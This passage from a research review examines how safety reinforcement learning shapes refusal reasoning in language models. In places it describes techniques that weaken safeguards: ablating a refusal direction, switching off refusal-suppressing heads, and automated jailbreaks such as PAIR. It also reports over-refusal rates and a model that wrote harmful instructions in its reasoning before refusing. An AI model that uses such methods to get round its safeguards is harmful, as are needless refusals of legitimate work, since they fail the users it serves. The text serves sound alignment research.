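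These results do not show that refusal reasoning comes from pretraining alone. Lee and colleagues assume that their models retain some knowledge from earlier safety training, and they warn that their method may fail on base models that lack this knowledge. The distilled models have no documented safety training of their own, but their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, went through RL with a safety reward. Reasoning that looks like part of the starting policy may therefore be left over from an earlier round of safety RL.

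### A refusal signal that disappears

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for signs of refusal in models that go on to comply. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers in ordinary conversations. They then tracked the probe's refusal score, which ranges from 0 to 1, token by token as models reasoned about harmful requests.

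In poorly aligned models, the score rose and then levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned ones. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Some better-aligned models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

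The researchers traced the drop to certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They isolated each head's output at the point of the drop by setting the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero, then ran the result through the probe. Most heads had little effect, but a few lowered the refusal score sharply. When they switched off the 3% of heads that suppressed refusal most, the rate of harmful responses fell below 10%.

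This is good evidence that those heads contribute to compliance, but weaker evidence that the model had intended to refuse. The probe learned from refusals that all came from harmful requests and normal answers that all came from ordinary chat, so it may have learned to detect harmful subjects. If so, a model planning a detailed answer about stealing wallets would have a high refusal score throughout its reasoning. Switching off the heads might also make a model refuse harmless requests, which tests on harmful prompts alone can't reveal.

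Yin and colleagues, who also use the size of the drop to select training data, acknowledge other limits. One pattern of activity can serve several tasks, so removing a head may damage unrelated abilities. Models can also partly compensate for missing components, which makes it harder to measure what those components do.

### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five reasoning traces for each, and then sampled five answers from each trace. In all four models, answers from the same trace varied substantially less than answers from different traces. The trace therefore influences whether the model refuses, which means the models had not always settled on an answer before reasoning.

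They then chose prompts for which the trace seemed to determine whether the model refused, and resampled the rest of the response after each sentence. In a distilled version of Llama, the first sentence was often enough to determine this. On one prompt about identity theft, the model always refused when the trace began with "someone is asking me" how to do it, and almost always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. A second distilled model, with a different base but the same teacher, responded to these openings in much the same way.

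These models could therefore continue a trace towards refusal or compliance, and the opening often determined which. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found a weaker effect of this kind in mathematics, where starting with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from RL. Safety RL might achieve a lot by changing only the first sentence of a trace.

The decision formed more gradually over the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, first with SFT and then with RL. This training may be the reason, but GPT-OSS-20B differs from the distilled models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RL was responsible.

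Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activity that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. All four models then complied more with harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than in earlier work on chat models without reasoning. Removing the direction also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems to be harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models than in chat models without reasoning.

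### How much deliberation the traces contain

A reasoning trace can affect the outcome without containing much deliberation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) uses several measures to study this distinction in four open reasoning models.

Ri and colleagues first trained a probe that used a model's internal activity at the first token of the trace to predict whether it would refuse. Given one response that ends in refusal and one that ends in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted refusal poorly. A blatantly harmful request makes refusal likely from the start, so early predictability doesn't mean the decision is final. The researchers accept that early predictability is not a flaw by itself.

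Their second measure is how much the decision to refuse can still change from a given point in the trace. They cut traces off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the remaining variation is 4q(1 − q). This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if a coin flip decided each response. The models averaged less than 0.2 at the 20% cut.

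They also compared each model's majority answer over 32 responses with reasoning to its majority answer over 32 responses without it. Between 70% and 97% of the answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Reasoning did not make any of the four models better at both declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The most direct measure tracks shifts between refusal and compliance in the reasoning text. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever the reasoning swung from one side to the other, they sampled 100 final responses from just before the swing and 100 from just after it. They called the swing performative if the refusal rate didn't change significantly.

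Real deliberation occurred, but it was rare. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of swings were performative. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the sampled responses already agreed. When a swing had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

Ri and colleagues studied the trace's effect averaged over thousands of prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues studied sentences only on prompts where different traces led to different outcomes. They seem to disagree about how much the trace matters because they asked different questions. Both found that the outcome is often settled early in the trace, at least in some models.

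The refusal cliff also seems to conflict with the early prediction of compliance, perhaps because the probes measure different things. Ri and colleagues trained their probes on what each model eventually did, whereas Yin and colleagues' probe may largely detect harmful subject matter. A model could represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and still be likely, from the first token, to comply.

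Most existing safety methods did not increase deliberation. Inserting safety reminders into the reasoning usually increased over-refusal and reduced the number of swings. Ri and colleagues also tested six training methods on the four models, and over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations. For Qwen3-8B, the ThinkSafe method reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Lee and colleagues reported that the same model refused only 1.2% of harmless prompts after ThinkSafe training. They used XSTest, while Ri and colleagues used a broader set of 2,885 harmless prompts, which probably explains some of the gap.

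### What a readable decision leaves open

A refusal score can be equally high whether the model reacted to the word "steal" or worked out what the user wants. A readable signal therefore shows that the decision to refuse is available, but not which strategy, if any, the model would use to reach it.

The traces from ThinkSafe are closer to evidence of a strategy because people can read them. But the classifier checked their safety, not their reasoning quality, and the instruction had already given the model its conclusion. Researchers could run a better test by giving the model matched harmful and harmless prompts and asking it to consider what the user might want, without revealing whether the request is harmful. They could then label the strategies and resample from the traces, as Ri and colleagues did, to check whether the reasoning affects the answer.

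This would also make the sampling test for discovery stricter. A strategy might be missing from thousands of ordinary samples but appear whenever an instruction asks for it. If safety RL later made it common without the instruction, the model would be using an existing strategy in a new setting.

Better reasoning could start from the rare swings that did change the outcome. The four models averaged 0.09 to 0.19 of these swings per trace, so a group of eight rollouts would contain about one. RL could sample them easily, but a reward for the answer alone would reinforce them only on prompts where the model's first judgment is often wrong.

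## Safety reinforcement learning after a supervised warm-start

Whether safety RL makes careful reasoning more common depends on the demonstrations, the RL prompts and what the reward measures. Several teams have varied these in safety runs that begin with a supervised warm-start. They mostly wanted to make models safer, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether RL discovers new refusal reasoning.

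### Teaching a model the rules

The usual two-step recipe goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach the first to align reasoning models with curated reasoning traces.

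*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes how researchers now carry out deliberative alignment. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A reward model filters these outputs. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a student model on the remaining examples, so the student has to recall the policy by itself. They often apply RL after this fine-tuning.

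This recipe deliberately includes appeals to rules in the demonstrations. If RL makes such appeals more common, it is sharpening a strategy or extending its use, which doesn't count as discovery under the demonstration test. A way of settling conflicts between two policies would be a better candidate for discovery, provided no demonstration contained one. But Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its procedure, so outsiders can't check whether any did.

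### How TARS trains a model

Kim and colleagues' method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), produced the football answers discussed earlier. They released the model, code and data. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that answers without a reasoning trace and had already learned to refuse some requests during instruction tuning.

1. **Warm-start.** They took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets and had DeepSeek-R1 write four traces and answers for each. Removing empty traces left about 3,600 examples. They did not require every example to be safe, because the aim was to teach ways of reasoning that RL could then select from.
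2. **Choice of prompts.** They assembled 2,000 prompts for RL and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. Some of the harmful prompts came from an automated search for requests that the warm-started model handled badly. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and half were "ambiguous", meaning harmless but likely to look harmful.
3. **RL.** They ran GRPO for three passes, with eight rollouts per prompt.

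The reward has a separate formula for each kind of prompt:

harmful prompts: reward = f × s

harmless and ambiguous prompts: reward = f × h

Here f is 1 if the response has both reasoning markers in the right order and 0 otherwise. The safety score s depends on m, the answer's highest score in any harm category. If m is below 0.1, s is 1; otherwise, s is 1 − m. The helpfulness score h comes from a general preference model and lies between 0 and 1.

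Safe answers to a harmful prompt all receive a reward of 1, so when all eight answers in a group are safe, their advantages are zero. Eight answers to a harmless prompt will rarely tie, because h varies continuously. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes the advantages as large for small differences in helpfulness as for large ones. Once the model is safe on most harmful prompts, it therefore learns mainly from prompts that it should answer.

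The run has 48,000 rollouts, like the worked example in the theory section. With an equal mix, only half respond to harmful prompts, so a rare refusal strategy has half as many chances to appear. The KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, is a much weaker limit.

The warm-started model already had some useful reasoning for RL to build on. In a trace from before RL, printed by Kim and colleagues, a user asks for the most profitable legal interest rate for payday loans. The model considers the legal limit, the borrower's ability to repay and the user's likely aims, then suggests a rate slightly above the limit it has just stated. In a trace from after RL, the user wants to remove a car's driver-assistance systems. The model again considers the law, the possible harm and the user's aims, and it also advises consulting a professional.

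These are single responses to different prompts, so they can't show whether RL added a strategy. A proper test would require labeling the strategies in all 3,600 training examples and in a large sample of traces from after RL. The public data makes this feasible, but Kim and colleagues did not do it.

### Light and heavy warm-starts

In the most informative experiment on TARS, Kim and colleagues varied how hard the warm-start trained the model on the demonstrations. They tried three settings, each followed by RL with several mixes of prompts, and plotted how often the resulting models resisted attacks against how often they answered harmless prompts. The curve through these points is the safety-refusal frontier, and a good training recipe moves it towards models that do both.

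They also sampled each warm-started model eight times on the harmless RL prompts and recorded the average and the best reward.

| Warm-start | Learning rate | Epochs | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Frontier after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.00001 | 3 | 0.893 | 0.947 | Worst |
| Standard TARS | 0.00003 | 3 | 0.912 | 0.950 | Best |
| Heavy | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.849 | 0.912 | Middle |

Kim and colleagues say the heavy warm-start produced strong safety reasoning, but after RL its frontier was narrower and the models refused more. They argue that heavy training made the model too confident in one way of reasoning, which left RL with fewer alternatives to explore. Their evidence is that the standard warm-start had the highest best-of-8 score, which they treat as a measure of diversity similar to pass@k.

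Best-of-8 is a questionable measure of diversity, because a model can score high by giving eight similar good answers. The gap between the best and average scores is a more direct sign of variety. It is 0.064 for the heavy warm-start, 0.054 for the lightest and 0.038 for the standard one, so the standard warm-start was the least varied by this measure. The gap is also imperfect, because scores can't exceed 1 and a high average leaves less room above it. Best-of-8 also fails to predict the order of the results, since the lightest warm-start scored well above the heavy one, but the heavy one had the slightly better frontier after RL.

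A simpler reading is that RL worked best from the checkpoint that already gave the best answers. The lightest warm-start hadn't learned enough, and the heavy one had begun to memorise, as its rising validation loss shows. Long supervised training can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs, which is called entropy collapse. This may have contributed, but these scores can't establish it. They don't measure variety in refusals either, because every prompt was harmless. The sampling test would need many more than eight samples, taken on harmful prompts and labelled by strategy.

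The experiment does show that the effects of the warm-start persisted through RL, since the models still differed after training with the same reward and algorithm. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly found that when different teachers wrote the demonstrations, the students differed in safety, and these differences persisted after GRPO. If RL could find the best refusal reasoning from any reasonable start, the differences should have shrunk a great deal. They may still shrink in much longer runs.

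### When every prompt is harmful

The football refusal came from a model that Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. In that kind of run, the reward rose to 0.9993 while the average response shrank to about 348 tokens.

That reward implies the run had almost stopped providing a signal. Any unsafe response loses at least 0.1, so at most 0.7% of responses could have been unsafe, and at least 94% of groups of eight were ties.

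Ties explain why nothing preserved the longer reasoning, but not why it got shorter. One possible cause is the format score. A response that reaches the 4,096-token limit before closing its reasoning gets zero, so shorter traces are less risky. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

They came close to testing whether a behaviour persists when its examples are removed from the data and a model is trained again. They removed the empty traces that had led another model to skip its reasoning. The harmful-only model that answered the football question was apparently trained without those traces, and it still wrote a few paragraphs before refusing. Skipping the reasoning entirely, the most extreme shortcut, thus seems to have depended on the demonstrations. The evidence covers one bad habit and comes from single examples, but few other safety experiments come as close to such a test.

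Mixing in harmless prompts made the reasoning longer, and including ambiguous ones reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Scoring harmful prompts with the preference model instead of the safety score produced a similar trade-off over a narrower range.

### Comparing RL with more supervised training

If the first supervised stage helps, more of it might do the work of RL. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same RL prompts and about the same amount of computing:

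- **More SFT** on eight new DeepSeek-R1 traces per prompt.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without sampling new ones as it learns.
- **RL without reasoning**, with the traces left out of both stages.

TARS had the best frontier. RL without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning, which suggests that training the model on its own scored responses helped more than extra traces did. Changing the mix of harmful and harmless prompts had little effect on the SFT and DPO models.

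TARS was also more robust than the SFT model under automated attacks, which search for wording that gets a model to comply. Under one attack, TARS resisted in 92.79% of the responses that closed their reasoning properly, compared with 82.73% for SFT. Under a second attack, the rates were 94.45% and 72.97%. However, the first attack disrupted the format of TARS responses more often, and only 69% of them closed their reasoning, compared with 92% for SFT. When malformed responses are included, the rates under the first attack are about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT.

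Some of this robustness may have little to do with reasoning. In one response to the first attack, the TARS model wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning section instead of reasoning, then refused in its final answer. The test counts this as a success because it grades only the final answer. Nothing in the reasoning section led to the refusal, so RL had apparently strengthened the refusal itself.

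The SFT comparison also has a serious weakness. Kim and colleagues ran the extra SFT at a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the rate of their warm-start. The resulting model scored only 10% on MATH-500, compared with 61% for the original chat model and 69% for TARS. They tried other versions, including one that kept the best eight of 16 traces according to the TARS reward, but none used a learning rate below 0.0001, the rate of the heavy warm-start. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of RL, because supervised training that damages a model this badly is a poor guide to what good demonstrations can achieve.

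Even if the advantage is real, a generalisation score can't show whether RL discovered new reasoning or sharpened what the demonstrations had taught. TARS should do better on unfamiliar prompts if RL discovered a better way to judge requests, but also if the demonstrations taught the model to infer intent and RL taught it when to rely on that inference.

Kim and colleagues also looked for an internal explanation by projecting each model's representations of attack prompts and of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts into two dimensions and measuring the margin between the two groups. The margin was 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. They suggest that training on helpful reasoning improves how the model represents the prompt before it starts to reason.

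RL without reasoning had the smallest margin but a better frontier than SFT, so the margin is an unreliable guide to safety. Projections of this kind can also distort distances. The attack prompts contained unusual strings tailored to each model, which may make them easy to separate from ordinary questions regardless of what the model understands about harm. Even a reliable margin would show only that the model distinguishes the prompts, not what strategy it then uses.

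The length of the reasoning gives a little more evidence about strategy. On a benchmark of unsafe requests, TARS averaged 290 tokens of reasoning for hate speech and 457 for requests for advice it may not be qualified to give. Reasoning longer about unclear cases is sensible, and Kim and colleagues regard it as the adaptive behaviour they wanted. But they don't report the same lengths for the warm-started model, so the pattern may have come from DeepSeek-R1's traces rather than from RL.

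### Safe answers already within reach

Pathmanathan and Huang provide some of the sampling evidence that TARS lacks. They trained six student models on traces from seven teachers and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a significant fraction of the prompts where a single response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

These prompts are well suited to sharpening. If a model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight responses are informative because they contain both safe and unsafe ones. The unsafe responses also tended to contain safety reasoning, so the students had learned to write such reasoning before they could reliably act on it.

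The researchers then traced the unsafe responses back to the original student models. They fed each response to both the fine-tuned model and the original, and compared the hidden states at the last token. These were more similar when the response was unsafe. After SFT, choosing the response with the least similar hidden states out of eight reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. After RL, the same method reduced it by 22% to 48%.

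Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the models retain unsafe behaviour from before safety training, even after RL. If they are right, RL shifts the balance between old and new behaviour without replacing the old. A more mundane explanation is that safety training changes refusals most, so low similarity may simply identify refusals. Under either explanation, the models could still produce both safe and unsafe answers after RL, as we would expect if sharpening were incomplete.

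### Rewarding the reasoning itself

TARS scores only the visible answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to grade whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The four scores count equally by default.

They compared the methods on Beyond Safe Answer, a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately. These are the results for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

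| Training | Reasoning score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 71.8 |
| SFT | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| TARS | 29.4 | 92.4 |
| GRPO with a single safety score | 27.3 | 98.8 |
| SAVeR² | 77.9 | 98.9 |

TARS raised the answer score by about 21 points but the reasoning score by only about 5, to a level no better than after SFT. Ordinary GRPO made nearly every answer safe but improved the reasoning even less. This is close to what the theory predicts when different kinds of reasoning lead to equally rewarded answers. But Sun and colleagues ran TARS on a different model than the original work used, and the benchmark judges reasoning by criteria similar to those in their own reward.

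A combined score for reasoning and answers fell from 78 to 52 without the extra reward for identifying risks, and to 48 without the extra reward for consistency.

SAVeR² therefore changed the written reasoning much more than answer-based rewards did, but this could still be sharpening. The SFT model's reasoning score was already 30.5. If it reasoned well 30% of the time on a given prompt, 76% of the four-rollout groups used here would contain at least one good trace. The average could also include prompts where the model never reasoned well. Gains on those would be better evidence of discovery, but Sun and colleagues don't separate them from the rest.

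A reward for good reasoning may help only when the model can already produce some. With a 1.5B model, SAVeR² reached a reasoning score of only 30.6, against 26.0 for SFT, even though almost all of its answers were safe. This smaller model trained on half as many examples, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

Sun and colleagues argue that their method draws out the model's own ability instead of copying the grader's. In one test, a 7B chat model that averaged 72.5% on two safety benchmarks graded a model that reached 97.5% after training, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the trained model had started at 53%, below the grader's score, and recognising a good refusal is easier than writing one. The grader also had guidelines for each prompt, written by another language model, that listed what sound reasoning should mention. These guidelines steered the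 grader towards certain strategies, though the trained model still had to produce those strategies before it could be rewarded for them.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, go further inside the model with a method called CRAFT. A first stage learns to separate the hidden states of safe, unsafe and undecided reasoning traces. During RL, a trace earns more when its final hidden state is close to the safe group and far from the unsafe one. The model also earns a consistency reward:

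consistency reward = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

p_z is the probability of safety read from the hidden state, and p_y is an outside evaluator's probability that the answer is safe. If p_z is 0.3 and p_y is 0.9, the reward is 0.4. The reward penalises a model that gives a safe answer while its hidden state looks unsafe.

CRAFT reduced a 4B Qwen3 model's average harmfulness score, which covers both reasoning and answers, from 0.524 to 0.099. The score was 0.371 without the consistency reward, 0.353 without the hidden-state reward, and only 0.279 without the reward for a safe answer.

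Luo and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that RL can't converge to a policy whose hidden state and answer clearly disagree. One assumption is that training can shift the hidden state slightly while leaving the output unchanged. A model could then receive more reward without any change to its written reasoning, so the proof doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In the experiments, a separate language model did rate the written reasoning as less harmful after RL.

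CRAFT is also unlikely to discover new refusal reasoning. Its safe group comes from traces labelled "safe" before RL, so the reward favours reasoning that resembles known examples. A sound but unfamiliar strategy could fall outside the group and lose reward.

Another method, RECAP, starts rollouts from flawed reasoning so that the model practises recovering. This could help with the rarity of real changes of mind, which Ri and colleagues found in roughly one in eight rollouts. A trace that continues the flawed reasoning is likely to end badly, so recovery earns a clear advantage. To test whether RL discovered how to recover, researchers could sample the pre-RL model many times from the same flawed openings. If it sometimes recovers, RL made an existing strategy more frequent.

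### Leaving out the warm-up

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the warm-start by training the 1.5B model with and without it and recording the training reward. The warm-start demonstrations teach a fixed pattern: assess the request, identify the harm, justify the judgment, then refuse and redirect the user to something safer.

| RL step | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 |
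| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 |

The model without the warm-up learned a good deal from RL alone, and its reward at step 100 was close to the warm-started model's at step 60. At step 100, the gap between the two models' rewards was about half its initial size, though it had widened since step 60. Training could last up to 160 steps, so the final difference is unknown.

The size of the early gap is hard to explain. The warm-up used 100 examples for one epoch with a batch size of 128, so the model was updated only once, with a learning rate of at most 0.000001. An update that small would normally change a model very little. The published settings may be incomplete, or part of the gap may be chance variation between two runs.

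Reading the traces could turn the experiment into a removal test. If the model that never saw the 100 examples still produces all five steps of the pattern, those examples can't have been their only source. Sun and colleagues report only the reward, which would rise for any reasoning the grader scored highly. The starting model had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so skipping the warm-up removed the most recent demonstrations but not the much larger set from earlier training.

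## Safety reinforcement learning without safety demonstrations

In TARS, Kim and colleagues used a warm-start to supply reasoning strategies for RL to amplify. Other teams have run safety RL without demonstrations of refusal reasoning. If careful reasoning still appears in those models, it must have come from RL or from earlier training.

### Rewarding only the verdict

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method, applying RL to three small instruction-tuned models and one base model. Each training prompt was labeled harmful or harmless but had no example response. The prompt template included instructions for the model to reason about the question's safety between one pair of tags, answer between another, and respond with something like "Sorry, I can't comply" if it judged the question unsafe.

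The reward has two parts:

harmful prompts: reward = a × F + b × R

harmless prompts: reward = a × F − b × R + h

F is 1 if the response uses the tags correctly, and R is 1 if the answer matches one of about 20 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The constants a and b are weights. A separate reward model provides the helpfulness term h, which is positive only for answers better than average for their prompt. For refusals, h is 0.

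As in TARS, nothing scores the reasoning itself, but the choice of training prompts gives careful reasoning some advantage. Half of the 3,000 main harmful prompts disguise or reword the request, and the harmless prompts include XSTest questions that only look dangerous.

Training for fewer than 200 steps was enough for large gains. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models before and after RL:

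| Model | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, PAIR | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

WildGuardTest is a fixed set of prompts, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request until the target complies. Over-refusal fell slightly in the two smaller models but rose in the largest. Supervised training on safety-reasoning traces also made the 3B Qwen model much safer, but it then answered only 74.9% of the harmless questions.

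Some of the improvement may come from the template, because the comparison doesn't include the instruction-tuned models with the template but without RL. Before passing an answer to a separate safety classifier, the safety test also checks it for the same kind of refusal phrase that the reward encouraged.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as drawing out a "latent safety awareness" that models acquire in pretraining. On this account, RL sharpens an existing ability or puts it to new use, and details of the method support this. The team collected the stock refusal phrases from the models' initial responses, so the models were already refusing some requests before RL. They also expected the template to make correct responses more likely at the start, which would improve coverage without any demonstrations.

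### Counting safety words

As evidence of deeper reasoning, AlphaAlign measured how readily a model uses particular words early in its response. The model first generates its most likely response to a prompt. A word's score is the sum of its probabilities of coming next at each early position in that response. If "illegal" has a probability of 0.2 at three positions and almost none elsewhere, its score is about 0.6. Because the score is a sum, it can exceed 1.

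They applied this to 100 harmful requests rewritten by PAIR, many of which tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". After RL, the 3B Qwen model scored higher on safety words such as "illegal" and lower on words that signal compliance, such as "here".

This shows that the model writes more about harm, but the template includes an instruction to do so. A model can also write "this is illegal" in reaction to a single alarming word. The score therefore can't distinguish careful judgment from a habit of calling things illegal, and it doesn't measure whether the starting model could produce the same reasoning.

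One printed example shows how hard that distinction can be. A prompt describes a comic high-school contest called "The Ultimate Exam Showdown" and asks for outrageous joke strategies, but also tells the model to open by promising step-by-step instructions for cheating. The AlphaAlign model states that cheating is unethical and refuses. A model trained on safety-reasoning traces instead offers silly tips, such as sending answers by paper plane. The refusal counts as a success because the prompt is labeled "unsafe", but a reasonable reader might call it over-refusal.

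### The same prompts with and without traces

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared RL with demonstrations more directly in *Beyond SFT*. They used STAR-1, a small safety dataset of prompts with reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the traces and trained another with RL on the prompts alone. The reward came from a general preference model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

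The safety tests were AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions with answers scored by a reward model, and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 risk categories. A higher score on either test means a safer model.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 traces | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| | RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 |
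| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 traces | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| | RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL did slightly better without the traces than SFT did with them. It also preserved other abilities. On AIME 2024, the distilled model scored 46.3% before safety training, 46.9% after SFT and 49.5% after RL. But neither safety benchmark includes harmless prompts, so some of RL's advantage could come from refusing more often in general. The RL model also had guidance from a preference model, which the SFT model lacked. A preference model is trained on many human judgments and can score one style of refusal higher than another.

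In one printed example, a user tells the RL model that a classmate, Erika, wished them dead, and asks how to do something bad to her without hurting her badly. The model's reasoning trace includes an inference that the user may be feeling hurt, a duty not to encourage harm, and a plan to suggest talking to a friend or counselor. This run used no safety demonstrations. But there is no response from the starting model to the same prompt, so RL may only have made this kind of reasoning more common.

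#### Why STAR-1 suits some models better

SFT on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that the STAR-1 traces suit the distilled model because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, which produced them.

To test this, they measured how familiar the dataset was to each model. For each text, they took the 60% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averaged their negative log probabilities. A lower average means the text is more familiar to the model. As they expected, the distilled model had consistently lower averages than Granite.

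The measure is indirect, and the models split text into different tokens, which can affect the average. Granite also started with a higher safety score, so it had less room to improve. RL raised Granite's score by a little over 0.05, more than SFT did but much less than the distilled model's gain.

If the explanation is right, it also weakens the case that RL found new reasoning in the distilled model. When a model already assigns high probability to a trace, leaving that trace out of training removes little, because the model can sample similar reasoning by itself.

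### How certain the model is after "wait"

Jia and colleagues also looked at words that often mark a change of direction in reasoning: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". At each one, they measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −sum of p × log₂(p)

Entropy is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. The researchers fed the same passages, written by the distilled starting model, to that model, the SFT model and the RL model. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps differences in the models' own writing from affecting the comparison.

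| Model | Unsafe prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

An entropy of 0.24 bits corresponds to a choice between two words with probabilities of about 96% and 4%. At 0.09 bits, the split is about 99% to 1%. Jia and colleagues conclude that RL suppresses unsafe exploration while preserving the exploration needed for mathematics.

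The fall in entropy shows that probability is concentrating on fewer continuations, which is consistent with sharpening, but it doesn't show whether the starting model already favoured those continuations. Suppose the starting model continues towards compliance 96% of the time and towards refusal 4% of the time. If RL changes this to 1% and 99%, entropy falls from 0.24 to about 0.08 bits even though the model has reversed its preference.

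The test used teacher forcing, and all the passages came from the starting model, so it can't detect a strategy that appears only in the RL model's own traces. SFT also lowered entropy almost as much as RL did, so low entropy doesn't identify what RL in particular contributed. A better test would sample fresh traces from all three models and compare their strategies.

### When no sampled answer is safe

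RL without demonstrations works much worse when the model rarely refuses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO on harmful prompts with a pass-or-fail safety reward and found that half of the groups of eight responses contained only unsafe responses, so they gave no reward signal.

They also found that on difficult prompts, the unsafe responses became more varied during training. Their explanation is that many GRPO runs add a bonus for entropy to encourage exploration. When every response within reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, only the entropy bonus and the KL penalty still affect training. The best policy then raises each response's starting probability to the power

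α = KL weight / (KL weight + entropy weight)

and rescales. Since α is below 1, this flattens the distribution. With equal weights, α is 0.5, and two kinds of unsafe answer that started at 90% and 10% end at 75% and 25%. The model explores, but only among ways of being unsafe.

GRPO alone gave erratic results across the models tested. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the average safety error, which combines three harmful-response rates with an over-refusal rate, only from 19.6% to 15.5%. It made Qwen3-4B slightly worse. One distilled model became much safer, but its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

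A supervised stage before GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's error to 12.5%. Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, reduced it to 1.9%. Beacon trains on a safe reference response to each harmful prompt during RL and makes several changes to the reward and the KL penalty. In a test of its components, adding the reference responses raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%.

Other teams also found that RL alone left a gap. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports that RL alone raised the average safety rate of a model that reads images and text from 43.9% to 81.6% across three attacks, while SFT alone raised it to 90.2%. On one attack, the rates were 59.5% after RL, 90.5% after SFT and 97.0% after both. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), RL without a supervised stage left a safety gap of more than 10 percent at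 three model sizes.

*CHASE* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which GRPO led a model to refuse some adversarial prompts, but inconsistently. The researchers sampled many responses at a high temperature, kept the best confirmed refusal for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on these refusals and some synthetic ones. Supervised training therefore did much of the sharpening that RL had not completed.

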